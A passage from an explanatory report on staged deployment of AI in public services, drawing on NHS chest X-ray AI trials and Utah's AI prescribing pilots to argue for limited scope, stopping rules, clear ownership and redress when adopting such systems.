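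Hospitals could also speed up approval without weakening it. At one trust, the clinical safety officer joined an extended project meeting to go through the hazards, which sped up approval. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues recommend simpler governance processes, as well as more time and dedicated expertise, in their fuller report on the same research, *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*.

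Waiting was a loss to patients only if the tools would have helped them. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of one common function, which moves suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. The researchers switched this function on and off by day at five trusts and analysed 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff.

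| Median time from X-ray | AI reordered the queue | AI did not reorder it |
|---|---|---|
| To the written report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

The reports came faster, but patients did not get scans sooner, and chance could easily explain the two-day difference in time to diagnosis. The hospitals probably lacked the capacity to act on faster reports. Woznitza and colleagues advise against reordering the queue for these patients. For this function, patients probably lost very little from the delay.

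The trial doesn't settle whether AI is useful as a second reader, because both groups had access to the AI's findings. Of the 558 people with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that was normal according to the radiology report but abnormal according to the AI. They waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days for people whose X-ray was abnormal according to both. Earlier action on the AI's finding might have helped some of them. But the AI and the radiology report disagreed on 30% of all X-rays, and in at least three-quarters of those cases expert reviewers found nothing to act on. Following up every disagreement would have used a lot of scarce scanner time.

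The second phase of the evaluation covered the tools in everyday use. The Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) reports lower overall costs and a negligible gain in health. Results varied between trusts for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. One trust had to stop using its tool when the supplier went bankrupt.

Many trusts were poorly equipped to monitor the effects, and this apparently played no part in which sites got funding. NHS England did require baseline data before releasing the money, but this delayed the trusts, seven of the ten networks struggled to provide the figures quickly, and many trusts still couldn't measure impact afterwards. Supporters of deploying early could point out that the requirement created work without securing the ability to measure impact, while supporters of waiting could point out that the programme went ahead without an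 ability it needed.

In June 2026, less than three months after the trial results, the government announced £20 million to put AI X-ray tools in every English trust by 2029. The Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) calls the technology "proven". It cites early data in which radiologists took an average of four days to analyse scans, compared with eight days "for the most complex cases previously". The two figures don't seem to cover similar cases. The expansion could still be sensible, since the tools seem affordable and staff like having a second reader. But it is an example of the momentum that Legara and colleagues fear, because the government expanded the programme while the best evidence on one of its main functions was negative.

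### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has approved a pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. The company Nolla Health runs it, so the state is the regulator and not the receiving institution, but a public hospital could copy the design. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments and that physician review loosens in three stages:

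- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
- After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

These numbers are large enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. If the AI makes a harmful choice for one patient in 1,000, there is about a 10% chance of at least one such case among the first 100 patients and about a 39% chance among the first 500. Even if the physician found no errors in 500 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 170. That rate is probably acceptable for acne creams, but it wouldn't be for insulin.

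A patient count alone is also a weak reason to relax review. If the physician had to correct 20 of the first 100 prescriptions, letting the 101st go out unchecked would be reckless. Review should be relaxed only after the AI has handled a minimum number of patients and kept its error rate below a set maximum.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also limits the permission to 12 months and to the services in Nolla's proposal, which can change only if all parties agree in writing. Nolla's terms of service, which the state reviews before launch, may not exclude Nolla's liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs. A patient whom the AI harms can therefore still seek a remedy under any law that the state hasn't waived. Nolla may share de-identified patient data with auditors whom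 the state has vetted.

An earlier case in Utah suggests how hard it can be to stop a pilot. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. In April the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Utah later expanded the wider programme, adding three pilots in October, one of them for prescription refills, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The new pilots involve outside evaluators, according to Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026). The board may have been wrong about Doctronic, but a body that can only recommend suspension can't ensure that a pilot is reversible.

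### What makes staged deployment a real middle course

An institution can call a deployment a pilot and still launch it at nearly full scale, with no plan for ending it. Staged deployment is a real compromise only if the institution limits the scope, writes the stopping rules in advance, gives an owner the power to apply them, and offers redress from the first day.

Limited scope is the main safeguard at the benefits office. Two reviewers can properly check 720 flags a month. If 180 of the 720 highest-scoring flags are right, and a proper check clears 95% of the 540 false ones, about 27 false flags will remain.

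| Choice | Wrong claims the system helps to find each month | People who wrongly lose a payment each month |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot on 720 flags | 180 | 27 |
| Full launch with two reviewers | 300 | 850 |

The pilot finds 60% as many wrong claims as the full launch and harms about 3% as many people. Avoiding delay is therefore a decent reason to run the pilot but a poor reason to launch in full. An office could reduce the harm further by also paying people until their appeals are over.

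Stopping rules have to be specific enough to apply without an argument. Xavier proposes "if-then" triggers, under which a certain pattern of incidents automatically brings tighter controls or suspension. At the benefits office, someone outside the fraud team could pick 50 stopped payments at random each month and decide them again from the file. If the reviewers who check the flags perform as hoped, six or seven of the 50 stops will be wrong. If they clear only half of the false flags, about 30 will be. The office could suspend the flags whenever more than ten stops are wrong.

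It should also give the pilot an end date, so that the people who want to continue have to make their case to the oversight panel. Without one, an official who wants to stop has to persuade everybody else. An end date therefore partly addresses the worry about momentum. Nobody has tested Xavier's proposed triggers, and a determined minister could rewrite them halfway through, but publishing the rules beforehand would at least make that visible.

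The owner must be able to apply these rules immediately. Some staff should keep selecting claims by hand throughout the pilot. This would let the office return to manual selection if necessary and would provide the clear comparison that Amsterdam lacked.

Redress has to be available before the evaluation is finished, because the first person harmed by a wrong decision will need it immediately. Régis and colleagues point to the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, where people can object to an automated decision and have a human reconsider it without procedural disadvantage. The benefits office should also keep a list of everyone whose payment stopped after a flag. If it later finds a fault, it can correct all affected cases, including those of people who never complained.

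### Which gaps can wait

A gap can stay open during a pilot if the pilot will help close it and nobody suffers lasting harm in the meantime. This test divides the benefits office's gaps roughly as follows.

| Gap | Can the office close it during the pilot? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No legal basis | No | Every payment it stopped could be unlawful |
| No owner who can stop the system | No | Nobody could end the pilot |
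| No reasons in letters, or no route to appeal | No | The first claimant affected needs both |
| No logs | No | The office couldn't reconstruct past decisions |
| No figures for the old process | No, unless it keeps running alongside | The comparison disappears once the system replaces it |
| No test on local claims | Only in part | Closed cases should come first, and live use may then reveal more |
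| Too few reviewers for full scale | Yes | The office can limit the number of flags |
| Poorly chosen threshold | Yes | Staff can adjust it as results come in |
| No budget beyond the first year | Yes | The office needs it before it expands |
| Unknown rate of rare errors | Only in part | A small pilot sees too few cases |

The last gap never closes completely, so monitoring has to continue after full deployment. Xavier suggests reviewing incidents, near misses and model updates every three or six months.

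Xavier also recommends classifying uses by how easily the institution can reverse an error. A badly drafted letter is easy to correct before it goes out, so the benefits office could start using a drafting tool with little more than an owner and a data protection check. Requiring every item in the table for that tool would create the kind of procedure that Pahlka criticises. When a mistake could make somebody lose their home, the office should close every gap marked "no" before the first live case, even if claimants or ministers have to wait.
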